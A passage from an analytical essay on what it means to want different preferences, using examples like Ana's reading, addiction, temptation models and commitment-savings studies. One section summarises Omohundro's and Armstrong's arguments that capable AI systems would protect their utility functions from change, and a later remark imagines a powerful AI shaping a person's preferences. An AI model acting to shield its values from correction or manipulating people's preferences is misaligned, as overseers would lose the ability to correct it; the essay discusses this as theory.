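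In a gentler version, Ana lives with a partner who is warmer to people who love books and can always tell when someone is pretending. If this warmth is worth 5 an evening, becoming a reader gives her 3.5 + 5 = 8.5, which is better than 7.5. The outcome reading fits her, since she wants the preference for the affection it brings. But the phone lock would be useless to her, because it would only make her read, and her partner would not be fooled. So here too, turning down the lock would not show that she has a higher-order preference. It would be better to ask whether she'd be satisfied with a pretence her partner couldn't detect.

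If the couple separated, the new Ana would keep reading because she would love it by then, but the present Ana would regard every evening spent on it as a loss. MacIntosh deals with a similar problem by building a condition into the new preference. The governor should come to prefer retaliating only against attackers whom the threat could have deterred, so that the governor doesn't retaliate when the threat could never have worked. Ana might likewise want a love of books that would fade if nobody cared about it any more, though her partner could reasonably object that this wouldn't be a love of books.

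A preference can also hurt the person who has it even when nobody else reacts to it. Liu mentions Goethe's young Werther, who wishes he didn't love Charlotte. She marries another man, and Werther's love makes him miserable whatever he does about it. If he wishes to stop loving her for that reason, he is wishing for relief, which again fits the outcome reading.

### When she does not know what she values

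The remaining assumption is that Ana knows what she values. Suppose she thinks two sets of values are equally likely to be her true ones. The bookish set gives a book evening 10 and a video evening 6, while the other set gives them 3 and 8. If she averages the two sets, a book evening scores 6.5 and a video evening scores 7, so she watches videos. Should she spend a month reading good novels, which would settle which values are hers?

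An agent deciding whether to find out which of its values is correct can easily make the mistake of judging the results by its present, divided values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) demonstrates this with an agent split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is correct. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. Its present values rate these at 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it decides not to ask. But it should judge each result by the value it will then know to be correct. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask.

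Ana would make the same mistake if she judged the outcome of her month by her present averages. She would expect 6.5 or 7 with equal probability, an average of 6.75, which is less than the certain 7 she gets from videos, so she wouldn't read the novels. If she judges each outcome by what she will have learned, she expects 10 or 8, an average of 9, and the month is well worth it. The argument that she must prefer her present preferences therefore doesn't apply to someone who is still finding out what their preferences should be. This supports the fourth meaning of her wish, in which she wants to be corrected.

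This explanation has limits. In a variant of Armstrong's case, the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1 on its divided values, while staying ignorant leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids a question whose answer it already knows. Armstrong's remedy begins with a rule borrowed from probability theory: an agent that knows what its values will be after learning more should hold those values now. Under this rule, Ana should already rank books above videos if she is certain that a month of novels would show her they are better. If she says she is certain but still watches videos, her problem is the gap between judgement and inclination, which more information won't close.

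The rule makes sense only for a change that teaches Ana something. If a drug could make anyone love anything, the fact that it would make her love books would be no evidence about the merits of books.

### Whether a utility function can contain meta-preferences

The calculation for the undecided Ana has a difficulty that came up in a LessWrong exchange about how to act when unsure of one's own utility function. One participant took "utility function" to cover all of a person's preferences, including preferences about preferences. Another replied that the term has meaning only in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, where a utility function represents a ranking of gambles, and that it is a mistake to use the term for a person's whole way of reflecting and deciding. As far as he could tell, a utility function could not contain meta-preferences, but he said the right mathematics might change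 his mind.

He himself suggested handling uncertainty about preferences by including the uncertain preferences in the description of the world and extending the utility function to cover them. The function U(o, p) does much the same for preferences about preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows this because Ana can rank gambles over outcomes that include her own preferences. In this sense, a utility function can contain meta-preferences.

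But he was right that knowing the possible utility functions and how likely each one is does not determine how to combine them. A utility function represents the same preferences among gambles if we double all its numbers. Suppose we double the bookish values to 20 and 12 and leave the others at 3 and 8. The average is now 11.5 for a book evening and 10 for a video evening, so Ana should read tonight, whereas before the doubling she should have watched videos. The relative weights must come from somewhere else, and he thought they had to come from the moral reasoning that produced the partial functions.

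The other participant worried about a regress. If the utility function is supposed to settle how to handle uncertainty about itself, one can be uncertain about that part too, and so on. He suspected that a precise formulation might make the problem disappear. It may, but Ana's wish to be corrected still has two parts. One is a ranking, which a utility function can represent. The other is a view about which kinds of reflection she would trust to revise that ranking, and she can't specify that view by writing down more utilities.

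### Artificial agents and Gandhi's pill

AI researchers have made a similar argument. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that most sufficiently capable AI systems would try to protect their utility functions from change. In his example, if an arsonist altered a book-loving agent so that it enjoyed burning books, its future self would destroy books instead of collecting and preserving them. That is a terrible result by the agent's present standard, so it has a strong reason to prevent the alteration. Armstrong likewise writes that preserving the value system is an instrumental goal for most value systems.

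Omohundro allowed for exceptions, two of which are also open to Ana. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, so that the agent values having one utility function over another. Or it might gain by showing an opponent that it had changed, for instance by adding a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it, as in MacIntosh's case of deterrence. The remaining exception, which has no obvious human counterpart, is that an agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use if storing the function took up much of its resources.

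The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general argument with a thought experiment. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to be killed. He would be perfectly content afterwards, but that makes no difference to him.

The thought experiment doesn't show that people who wish for different preferences are confused, because the same reasoning leads a smoker who values her health to accept a pill that removes her craving. Both Gandhi and the smoker judge the pill by what they care about now. They choose differently because Gandhi's present preferences already lead him to act as he thinks best, while the smoker's craving does not. The thought experiment does show why Ana, if she really ranks videos first, should give little weight to the assurance that "you'll love it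 once you've changed", since that would be true of nearly any successful change of taste, including Gandhi's.

How firmly a person should resist a change depends on the stakes. In the formula for Ana, the loss from a change is the shift in her behaviour multiplied by how much she minds it. For Gandhi, both factors are enormous. For a pill that made somebody prefer folk music to jazz, the loss might be so small that they would take it if they were paid the price of a concert ticket.

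People also differ from the agents in these arguments in ways that weaken the conclusion, since few of us have a complete ranking of preferences to protect. Someone who has never formed a view about opera, for example, can come to love it without violating any earlier ranking. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post comparing Savage's framework with Jeffrey's, asks for a theory that could describe agents whose preferences are incomplete or inconsistent but who modify themselves to become rational, which sounds a lot like a person growing up.

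Not every possible agent defends its values. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that pursues one goal before a planned change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking the change. Many people seem to feel this way about their tastes, even if not about their morals. For example, they expect to like different music at sixty and don't try to prevent it.

A person who wants her preferences to be coherent still has to decide which of them should give way. *Recognising the importance of preference change* treats the desire for consistency between one's preferences as a possible third-order preference. If Ana has this desire, she could satisfy it either by becoming a reader or by deciding she is happy with her videos and giving up the wish.

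## Asking questions that tell the meanings apart

There are several ways to check what a smoker means when he says he wants to quit, and they can give different results. In the talk about an imagined system that respects how people want to grow, Steiner lists three possible meanings. The smoker might mean that he would take a pill that stopped him smoking if someone offered it. He might mean that he has certain feelings about smoking and talks about it in certain ways. Or he might mean that, if he were training a superhuman AI, he would try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among his real preferences.

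Any of these can be true without the others. A man who never complains about cigarettes might still take the pill, since he would lose nothing by it. Another might complain every day but turn the pill down because he'd miss standing outside with his colleagues or wants to beat the habit himself. A third might refuse the pill because he plans to smoke until he retires, but still edit the code because he doesn't want a machine to promote his smoking. A fourth might take the pill but leave the code alone because he believes anybody who still wants a cigarette should be able to get one.

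Steiner thinks these actions and feelings share a pattern but no essence, because preferences are themselves patterns we use to predict and describe people. If he is right, there may be no answer to which of the three is the real wish to quit, but a doctor offering a pill still needs to know whether the patient would take it.

Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. Frankfurt observed that "A wants to X" conveys very little by itself. It can be true of someone who feels nothing at the prospect, who believes he doesn't want it, or who would rather die than do it. He adds in a footnote that the same goes for wanting to want something. So we could trust Ana completely and still have to ask her more. Five questions are especially useful:

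1. If you got the outcome without changing, would you still want to change?
2. If you changed but the outcome stayed the same, would you still want the change?
3. Would you still have the wish if a certain belief of yours proved false?
4. On what conditions do you hold it?
5. What would you give up for it?

### Separating the change from its results

A LessWrong post about wanting to want begins with a clear example of the outcome reading. The writer is sleepy, wants to be alert, and has a can of Mountain Dew, which contains caffeine but tastes horrible to the writer. Liking Mountain Dew would be convenient. If someone offered a caffeine tablet, though, the writer would presumably have no more reason to want to like Mountain Dew.

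With Ana we have to describe the outcome more carefully. We might ask, "Suppose you were going to read every evening next month anyway, and you'd enjoy it. Would you still want to prefer reading?" If we leave out the enjoyment, she may say yes only because she imagines a month of dull evenings. She could enjoy reading without preferring it, just as many people enjoy parties they would rather have skipped. If she says no, the outcome reading fits. If she says yes, we can ask what would be missing. If she answers, "My partner would be able to tell," she has named another outcome, so we should add it to the description and ask again. If she answers, "I'd still be someone who would rather watch videos," that suggests the higher-order reading.

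We can also suppose that Ana came to love books but read no more than she does now. If she would still want the change, she values the preference itself. If she wouldn't, she may want only the outcome, or she may want to act on a love of books. We can tell which from her earlier answer. If she would want to change even if the evenings were guaranteed, but not if the new preference never moved her to act, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

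Both questions lead to the wrong reading if we name the wrong outcome. Frankfurt's physician wants to crave a drug because he thinks the craving would help him treat his patients. He probably wouldn't want it if he could help them just as much by reading a good memoir of addiction, and he wouldn't want it if it taught him nothing useful. His wish therefore fits the outcome reading, unless he is also curious about the craving itself. But if we assume that the outcome he cares about is taking the drug, he seems to value the craving for its own sake, because he would still want it even if he could take the drug without it, and even if he never took the drug.

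The same LessWrong post describes Mimi, who is addicted to heroin. She is upset by how much of her time she spends wanting it, and she may go into rehab to stop wanting it. One commenter imagined a "Heroin 2.0" that didn't damage her health or sap her motivation to do anything else, and thought wanting it would bother Mimi much less. That would make her wish to stop wanting heroin mostly an outcome wish. He added that if she still objected, her objection might be left over from when the drug was dangerous, and she could safely ignore it.

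This last step is too quick. Mimi may hate how often she thinks about the drug and how she plans her day around it, and a harmless drug could affect her in the same way. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who experiences his craving as a force that isn't his own, would hardly feel better if he learned that the drug was safe. If Mimi would keep her wish even with every harm she can name removed, that is some evidence for the higher-order reading, and we would need a further reason to call the wish a mistake.

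### When the wish rests on a belief

Larry, the post's other character, is gay but was raised to believe that homosexuality is wrong. His attraction to his neighbour Ted repels him, and he desperately wants not to feel it. His wish has the same form as Mimi's, yet the post's author was inclined to think that Mimi's wish was her own and that Larry's came from outside him, through his upbringing. One reader was bothered that they couldn't see how to tell the two kinds of wish apart.

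We can ask Larry whether he would still want to be straight if he became convinced that there was nothing wrong with being gay. The commenter who invented Heroin 2.0 thought Larry wouldn't. On this view, Larry really wants to do the right thing but has a false belief about what that is. Correcting the belief would end the conflict, though his attraction to Ted would be as strong as before.

Larry could lose his reasons for the wish by learning something, whereas removing Mimi's would require somebody to invent a new drug. A friend who helped Larry suppress the attraction would therefore be acting on a wish he would withdraw if he knew more.

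The commenter supported this with an analogy about creatures whose whole morality consists of sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. Some of them have convinced themselves that 11 isn't prime, and they persecute anyone who likes heaps of 11. A creature that likes such heaps but grew up among the persecutors feels guilty, although it has done nothing wrong by its own standard. Another commenter replied that Larry's parents could tell the same story with 9 in place of 11.

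That is a fair objection to the analogy, which assumes that the parents are the ones in error, but it does less damage to the question. Larry can tell us whether his wish depends on the belief even if we disagree with him about whether the belief is true. Asking him helps guard against observers' tendency to judge such cases by their own view of the desire. Knobe argues on The Experimental Philosophy Blog that people think a desire for heroin lies outside someone's true self because it is a desire for heroin, whatever the person thinks of it. We should therefore question Mimi about her beliefs as readily as we question Larry about his.

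Larry might also say that he would still want to change. If he lived where there were very few gay or bisexual men and couldn't afford to move, he might want to be attracted to women just to improve his chances of finding a partner. Then we should go back to the outcome and ask whether he would still want to change if he lived in a large city. Or his disgust might outlast the belief that produced it. Another commenter imagined Darryl, who is also gay and repelled by it, but wishes he could stop being repelled. Larry could well become like Darryl after changing his mind, and he would then need help with the disgust.

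Ana's wish may rest on a more ordinary belief, such as that readers sleep better than people who watch videos. If she learned that this was false and lost interest in books, then her wish was for better sleep.

### Conditions and prices

Many wishes about one's own preferences have unstated conditions, a point Armstrong makes about meta-preferences in general. Some wishes are unconditional, such as wanting to be more generous. But a person may also want to accept a philosophical position if given a very convincing argument for it, or to stop supporting a cause if it leads to disasters. Armstrong's oddest example is someone who wants to keep believing something even against strong evidence, but would want to abandon the belief if most of their social group did.

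The condition Ana attaches to her wish can be more informative than the wish itself. "I'd like to prefer reading if the books turn out to be as good as people say" means she wants her preferences to follow the evidence, so we should lend her some books. "I'd like to prefer reading as long as my friends do" suggests she mostly wants to fit in. The physician's condition is that he must be unable to get the drug once the craving starts. If we ignored that and gave him the craving while he could get narcotics, we would satisfy the words of his wish but quite possibly ruin his life.

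The word "if" isn't very important. Armstrong notes that we can often describe the same attitude with or without a condition, since for someone who finds chocolate delicious, "I love chocolate" may mean much the same as "I love delicious things". So when Ana states no condition, we shouldn't conclude that she has none. We can suggest a few conditions and see whether she objects.

We can learn how much the wish matters to Ana by asking what she would give up for the change of preference, and we learn more if we also ask what she would give up for the phone lock. With the earlier numbers, an Ana who cares only about outcomes would give up slightly more for the lock, while one who adds a bonus of 5 for having the preference would give up more than twice as much for the change. One who was only making conversation would give up nothing for either. The comparison can mislead us about an Ana who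 cares what her choices show about her but mainly wants to avoid guilt, because she too would give up more for the lock.

On the conflict reading, what she would give up to change her tastes depends on when we ask. At breakfast she might give up a restaurant dinner to have them changed, and at nine in the evening she might give up the same dinner to keep them. This reversal also fits the outcome reading, so the next morning we should ask what she thinks of the answer she gave the night before. If she calls it a lapse, the outcome reading still fits. If she says she had a point, she probably has two preferences that both deserve consideration.

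| What Ana says | What she probably means |
|---|---|
| "If I had the evenings, I wouldn't need to change." | Outcome reading |
| "I'd want to change anyway, but only if I then acted on it." | Higher-order reading: she wants the preference to move her |
| "I'd want to love books even if I never got to read them." | Higher-order reading: she wants the preference itself |
| "I'd want it if the books were really that good." | She wants her preferences to follow better information |
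| "I'd want it today and refuse it tonight, and I'd mean both." | Conflict reading |
| "I wouldn't give up anything for it." | She is saying the expected thing, or the wish is very weak |

### Why the answers can mislead

All five questions require people to imagine themselves in some other state, which they do badly. Michael Sayette and colleagues tested this with 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). One group was craving a cigarette when they predicted how a craving would affect them at a later session. A second group made the same kind of prediction while they had little craving, and a third group provided a comparison. The second group underestimated how much they would value a cigarette once they craved one. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, most smokers have little craving when they decide to quit.

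Craving also changes how much people will pay. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, a 2021 study of people with opioid use disorder, found that participants were willing to pay more for goods connected with their drug use when they craved the drug more, but not for unconnected goods that they otherwise found equally desirable. Mimi's answer about what she would give up to be free of heroin could therefore be very different an hour later, even if her opinion of everything else in her life stayed the same.

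The smokers misjudged how strong a later desire would be. Mimi can likewise be badly mistaken about how hard it will be to refuse heroin tonight and still be right that she'd rather not want it, so we shouldn't conclude that the answer she gives while craving is the honest one. Her calm answers are better evidence of what she values than of what she will do, so a questioner should ask her in both states and keep the two sets of answers separate.

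People can misjudge even their mildest tastes. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* (2019), Armstrong describes someone who wants apples today and expects to want them again tomorrow, but will want oranges instead. He takes this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period rather than at a single moment.

The questions can also change what they are meant to measure. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong points out that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment and call up the rest when something prompts them. He wants a preference learner to estimate how a person would respond to one short prompt, such as a friend's question, before anything else had influenced them. He expects responses to contradict one another when the wording, the time or the person asking changes. When a reader asked whether such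 prompts reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer, he replied that they do a bit of both, but that the answers aren't random and the pattern of contradictions is informative.

*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates this with an invented case in which someone says what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the seller truthfully calls the violin "handmade". An investigator who could ask the same person hundreds of times, each time as if for the first time, would see all this, but a real one can ask only once or twice before the person's attitude to the violin changes.

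Ana is in the same position. After ten minutes of questions about phone locks, she may have thought harder about reading than she had all year. A commenter on the violin example asked why later answers should count as the spoiled ones, since opinions usually improve with thought. That depends on what we want to know. Her first answer is better evidence of what she meant by the remark when she made it, while her later answers may be better evidence of what she would endorse. But she might give a careless answer early on and then defend it to stay consistent. So it is sensible to start with an open question, such as "What would be different if you did prefer reading?", and return to the more pointed ones on another day.

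Some of the questions also describe situations very far from anyone's life. Armstrong gives the example of a rich person who says, "If I were poor, I would prioritise saving over consumption," but who would in fact prioritise consumption if they became poor. If someone says they would ask their personal accountant for advice, we can discount that because they have misunderstood poverty. But it is unclear whether the rich person's present judgement about saving or the one they would have when poor should count. If we use the present judgement, the person may later resent being bound by it. They don't hold the other judgement and may never hold it, and it could depend on whether they became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. Anyone who controlled how they became poor, such as a powerful AI, could then choose their preference too.

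"If I had an easier job, I'd love books" has the same weakness. Ana doesn't have the job, and the kind of person she would be in it may depend on whether she left her old one through promotion or dismissal. Harmless heroin is even stranger, because the word "heroin" mostly brings to mind danger, dependence and lost ambition. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong observes that preferences usually become weaker when things we normally associate with each other no longer occur together. He suggests starting with the assumption that such situations are bad ones to enter. A questioner only needs to give answers about them less weight, so Mimi's answer about Heroin 2.0 should count for less than her answer about next week. If Ana can't imagine a year at a remote station without books, we can ask about a fortnight's holiday.

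Even perfect questions would often get the answer "partly". Ana may want better evenings, want to be a reader, and want her friends to stop teasing her, all at once. The formula U(o, p) allows for this, and how much she would give up for each option gives a rough idea of the proportions. If she would give up a week of holiday for the change and half a week for the lock, then better evenings account for about half of what she wants, assuming that both would work equally well and that she'd enjoy the books equally.

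Most people can't be that precise. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, notes that people can't hold a complete model of themselves in their heads. Often the best they can do is state general principles, which don't determine any one preference exactly and may change from day to day. If Ana says she doesn't know whether she would still want to change, she may be describing herself accurately. A friend could offer her something easy to undo, such as a novel and a weekend without the phone, and see how she likes it.

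## Inferring the meaning from choices

If Ana can't say what she wants, her friend could look at what she chooses. Her choices after dinner won't help much, because she watches videos nine evenings in ten, and that is consistent with almost any meaning of her wish. The arrangements she would make at breakfast are more useful. Suppose she can choose then between three menus for the evening: only the book, because the lock keeps her phone in its drawer; both the book and the phone; or only the phone, because she has left her books at work.

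Someone who is never tempted and knows what she will want judges a menu by its best option. An extra option can't make her worse off, so she would pay nothing for the lock. If Ana pays for it, she must expect to be worse off with her phone in reach.

### Paying for fewer options

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, worked out what such choices reveal. They imagine a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but craves a hamburger by lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go to an ordinary one and resist. In their model, a menu A is worth

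U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u ranks the options as she would if each were the only one available, and v measures how tempting each one is. (In Ji's formula for pride and guilt, v stood for an ideal ranking instead.) She picks the option with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between what she judges best and what tempts her. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option on the menu and the one she picks.

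Let u be 10 for reading and 6 for videos, as before, and let v be 0 for reading and 3 for videos.

| Menu | Calculation | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book | (10 + 0) − 0 | 10 |
| The book and the videos | (10 + 0) − 3 | 7 |
| Only the videos | (6 + 3) − 3 | 6 |

With both options open, reading scores 10 and videos score 9, so Ana reads. But she loses 3 points by resisting the phone, so the lock is worth 3 points to her even though it wouldn't change what she does. If the videos had a temptation of 5 instead, they would score 11 and she would give in. The open menu would then be worth 11 − 5 = 6, no more than having only the videos, and the lock would be worth 4.

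Her ranking of the three menus shows whether she expects to resist the videos. If she ranks the open menu strictly between the other two, she expects to read but to find resisting hard. If she ranks it no higher than the menu with only the videos, she expects to give in.

The Ana who reads one evening in ten presumably faces stronger temptation on some evenings than on others. If the temptation is 3 on one evening in ten and 5 on the rest, the open menu is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1 on average. Our earlier figure was 6.4 because we did not subtract anything for willpower. This average goes beyond Gul and Pesendorfer's own model, which excludes random temptation.

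Their formula follows from four axioms. Three are the usual axioms of expected utility theory, applied to menus: the person's ranking of menus is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third menu doesn't reverse their order. The fourth, Set Betweenness, is that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu containing everything in both ranks no higher than A and no lower than B.

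Set Betweenness holds if options Ana doesn't choose can only hurt her, and if only the most tempting of them matters. Both assumptions can fail. Gul and Pesendorfer note that temptations might accumulate. Ana might manage to read with her phone beside her, or with the television on, but find the two together worse than either alone. Gul and Pesendorfer's model rules this out, which keeps it close to the standard theory and makes it easier to attribute any difference in behaviour to temptation.

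Ana's eagerness for the lock also doesn't show that she has a weak will. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person's demand for restrictions grows as u and v move further apart, while her self-control depends on how far the ranking she acts on, u + v, differs from v. The two can vary independently. In the table, Ana resists every time and would still pay for the lock.

None of this requires Ana to care about her own preferences. Her u depends only on what she does, and resisting is unpleasant in the way a headache is. If a pill made videos no more tempting than books, the value of the open menu would rise from 7 to 10, which is what the lock gives her, so she would be indifferent between changing her inclinations and locking up the phone. If the phone were already locked away, the pill would have no value to her. Someone who fits the outcome reading would behave this way, so buying a lock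 can't show by itself that a person has a higher-order preference.

It also doesn't rule out the conflict reading. In a theory that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955, people's preferences change between the morning and the evening, and the morning self limits the evening self's options. Gul and Pesendorfer assume instead that Ana's preferences stay the same all day and that temptation makes her worse off. When she always gives in, the two theories predict the same choices. But on Gul and Pesendorfer's theory the lock clearly makes her better off, while on Strotz's it helps the morning Ana and frustrates the evening Ana, so there is no clear gain. However many locks she buys, we can't tell from those choices whether the evening Ana's preferences should count.

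### What it means to prefer a preference in Ji's model

Ji tries to connect choices with a wish to care about different things. In Ji's model, "preferring a preference" means only preferring to behave as if one had it. An evaluator ranks acts of choosing, and a chooser, who can be the same person, performs them. Each act is written (x, A), meaning that the chooser picks x when everything on menu A is available.

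Several of the axioms limit what the evaluator may care about. Only the option picked counts, so if Ana picks a book from a menu that also contains videos and a crossword, it doesn't matter which of the other two came second. The evaluator also attaches no special value to being indifferent. That excludes some real people, such as a mother in one of Ji's examples who has a favourite child and thinks she ought not to. The evaluator must also have an ideal ranking of the options that stays the same on every menu, and her ranking of acts must obey the usual rules of expected utility theory.

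Ji's distinctive axiom, Relativity, is that for any two menus, some choice from one is exactly as good as some choice from the other. The axiom reflects the idea that the quality of a choice depends on the alternatives. Suppose an investor wants a partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when $30 was available. The investor should prefer the first candidate, even though that candidate ended up with less. If Relativity failed, every choice from one menu would be better than every choice from some other menu, and the evaluator would evidently be judging what was on the menus instead of how people chose.

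The matching choice may be a mixture of options. When parents ask a child which of them he likes better, he can offer to toss a coin, which gives neither parent a reason to be pleased or hurt. Relativity also implies that all vacuous choices (those with only one option) are equally good, because the chooser's preference did not affect the outcome of any of them.

People also care about what happens, so Ji extends the model to include outcomes. Relativity then requires only that every menu have some option or mixture that is equally good whether a person picks it willingly or just receives it. This gives the formula used earlier, u(x) + v(x) − v(r(A)).

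Comparing how much Ana values each kind of evening when it is her only option and when she chooses it freely would show whether she feels pride or guilt. A book evening might be worth 10 to her and a video evening 6 when each is her only option. If the book evening is worth 15 when she picks it over videos, and the video evening is still worth 6 when freely chosen, the extra 5 is pride in choosing the book. If the book evening stays at 10 but a freely chosen video evening falls to 1, the missing 5 is guilt.

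The 2025 version of the paper starts with people who care only about choosing and adds outcomes later. The 2026 version by Ji includes both from the start and describes choices more as evidence about the chooser. Ana might want to pick the book with her phone beside her partly because this would show her that she is the reader she hopes to be, which an evening with the lock could not do.

### Whether behaving as if is enough

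Ji's model fits a wish to choose well better than a wish to love something, because a woman who picks the book gladly and one who picks it reluctantly make the same choice. Ji accepts this and uses an example to distinguish the model from Frankfurt's second-order desires. A killer who has decided not to kill may still want to be rid of the desire to kill.

Suppose there are three options, a book, videos and a crossword. Chance will decide which two Ana can choose between, and she must say beforehand what she would pick from each pair. We can infer her whole ranking from her plan, and Ji shows that the model also covers preferences over such plans. But even if Ana plans to pick the book whenever it is available, she could still be doing so reluctantly.

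If we define preference through choice, as Samuelson did, the model misses nothing. Someone who would behave in every situation as if she preferred books does prefer them, and any remaining reluctance is a fact about her feelings. If preferences are states of mind, though, the model captures something closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition, the wish for a certain desire to guide what she does. Even that isn't quite right, because a different desire could produce the same behavior. If Ana picks the book to impress a flatmate, she behaves as if she preferred reading, but her desire is to be admired.

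Ji's model still improves on a model of temptation alone, because many people want to choose the book themselves and wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else made them read it.

### The same choices from temptation and from guilt

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is a special case of Ji's, in which people judge every choice by how far it falls short of the best option on their ideal ranking. The mathematics is the same, but v has a different meaning in Ji's model, which makes Ana's choices harder to interpret.

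In the table, v was 0 for reading and 3 for videos. For Gul and Pesendorfer, the 3 measures how strongly the videos tempt Ana. In Ji's terms, it measures how strongly she thinks she ought to choose the videos, and so how guilty she feels when she reads instead. Suppose her sister makes the videos for a living, and Ana feels she should be supporting her. Ana would rather read, and she would give up 3 points to have the phone locked away so that she could read without guilt. She would still value the three menus at 10, 7 and 6, so we can't tell from these values whether she is avoiding a temptation or a duty.

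This motive is fairly common. Ji cites experiments in which people avoided an opportunity to be generous, much as someone might cross the road to avoid a charity collector. When a person pays to remove an option, we can infer that the option has some influence on them, but not whether they approve of that influence.

A demand for more options would be a better sign of a higher-order preference. If Ana gets 5 points of pride from choosing the book and is sure she will choose it, the open menu is worth 15 to her and the lock is worth 10. She would give up as many as 5 points to keep the phone on the table so that she could ignore it. This can't happen in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where an option that nobody takes can't make a menu better. But people also want options for more ordinary reasons, such as not knowing how tired they will be, so Ana's demand for the phone would be evidence of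 pride only if she were confident that she wouldn't use it.

Ji describes a more striking sign, which is that someone might remove his own best option. A man dividing money with a stranger can choose either $5 each or $6 for himself and $4 for the stranger. He expects himself to be selfish and would be proud to choose the even split. If he could also choose $7 each, he would obviously do so, but he would have no reason for pride because he would give up neither money nor fairness. If he values the pride more than the extra $2, he would secretly remove the $7 option beforehand. Theories of temptation can't explain this, because he would have chosen that option and it is the best by both of his standards, money and fairness.

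Few people would deny a stranger $2 in order to feel better about themselves, and those who considered it might feel guilty. Ji recognises this difficulty and connects it with work by the economists Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024). If people have feelings about choosing, they can also have feelings about choosing a menu, so we can no longer infer from their choices which menu would make them happiest. Bernheim and colleagues therefore combine choices with people's reports of feelings such as pride and guilt. This is a sensible remedy, though it requires asking people questions as well as observing their choices.

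Ji also proposes a way to test the axioms without asking people how they feel. A recipient who cares only about money sees how each candidate behaved in an earlier game, then chooses one to divide the next sum. The divider will choose between an even split and a selfish one. The recipient should rank candidates who chose fairness over selfishness first and those who did the opposite last. Candidates who had no alternative, or who took an option that was best for everyone, should tie in the middle.

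This could show that people rank one another's preferences in the way the axioms require, but the recipient wants a fair divider only because he wants the money. He fits the outcome reading described for Ana. A selfish divider whose broken equipment could pay out only even splits would suit him just as well. So a ranking of preferences can satisfy all of Ji's axioms even if no one values a preference for its own sake.

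### Commitments that people accept in practice

Many people accept restrictions on themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a Philippine bank to design a savings account that restricted customers' access to their own money. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of those, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

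The researchers had also asked hypothetical questions about waiting for money. Women who were more patient about future trade-offs than about present ones were significantly more likely to open the account. We'd expect this if the account appealed to people whose considered ranking differs from their inclination when the moment arrives. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* reports that after twelve months, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. That average includes everyone who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was presumably much larger.

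These savers may have wanted to repair a roof or pay school fees without wishing that they loved saving. Some may not have had a problem with temptation, since a locked account also gives people an excuse to refuse when a relative asks for a loan.

Smokers were less willing to commit themselves. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, recruited about 2,000 smokers in the Philippines and offered some of them a contract. Smokers who signed put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed, but the offered group as a whole was still 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. If the offer affected only those who signed, it raised their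 chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

The low take-up doesn't show that the other 89% had no wish to quit. Suppose a contract would raise a smoker's chance of quitting from 10% to 40%, but he would lose a $100 deposit if he failed. Since he would still have a 60% chance of failing, signing makes sense only if quitting is worth more than $200 to him (0.3 × $200 = 0.6 × $100). Someone who wants to quit, but not that much, should refuse, and so should someone who expects the contract to make little difference. A smoker who wants to be able to say he quit without help may also refuse.

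The contract's effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, six months after the deposits had ended. So the effect of a restriction can apparently outlast the restriction, perhaps because the craving fades in people who go without cigarettes for long enough. This complicates the contrast between locking the phone away and changing one's tastes. Ana might buy the lock hoping to need it for only one winter, after which she would prefer books. Her friend would then be wrong to infer from the purchase that she cared only about her evenings. He could check by offering her a lock that she was certain to need forever.

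These studies are also limited because people could choose only whether to restrict or penalise their behaviour, not whether to change their preferences. A closer test of the higher-order reading would let smokers choose between a deposit contract and a craving-reducing medicine that were equally likely to help them quit. Smokers who cared only about their lungs should have little reason to prefer either, except to avoid the discomfort of craving or the medicine's side effects.

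Laboratory experiments can reveal more about why people want restrictions. In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, Séverine Toussaert (2018) gave participants a tedious task and tempted them with a story they could read during it. They first ranked menus that did or didn't give them access to the story. A random mechanism then decided which menu each participant got, so some who had wanted the restriction still had to choose whether to read the story.

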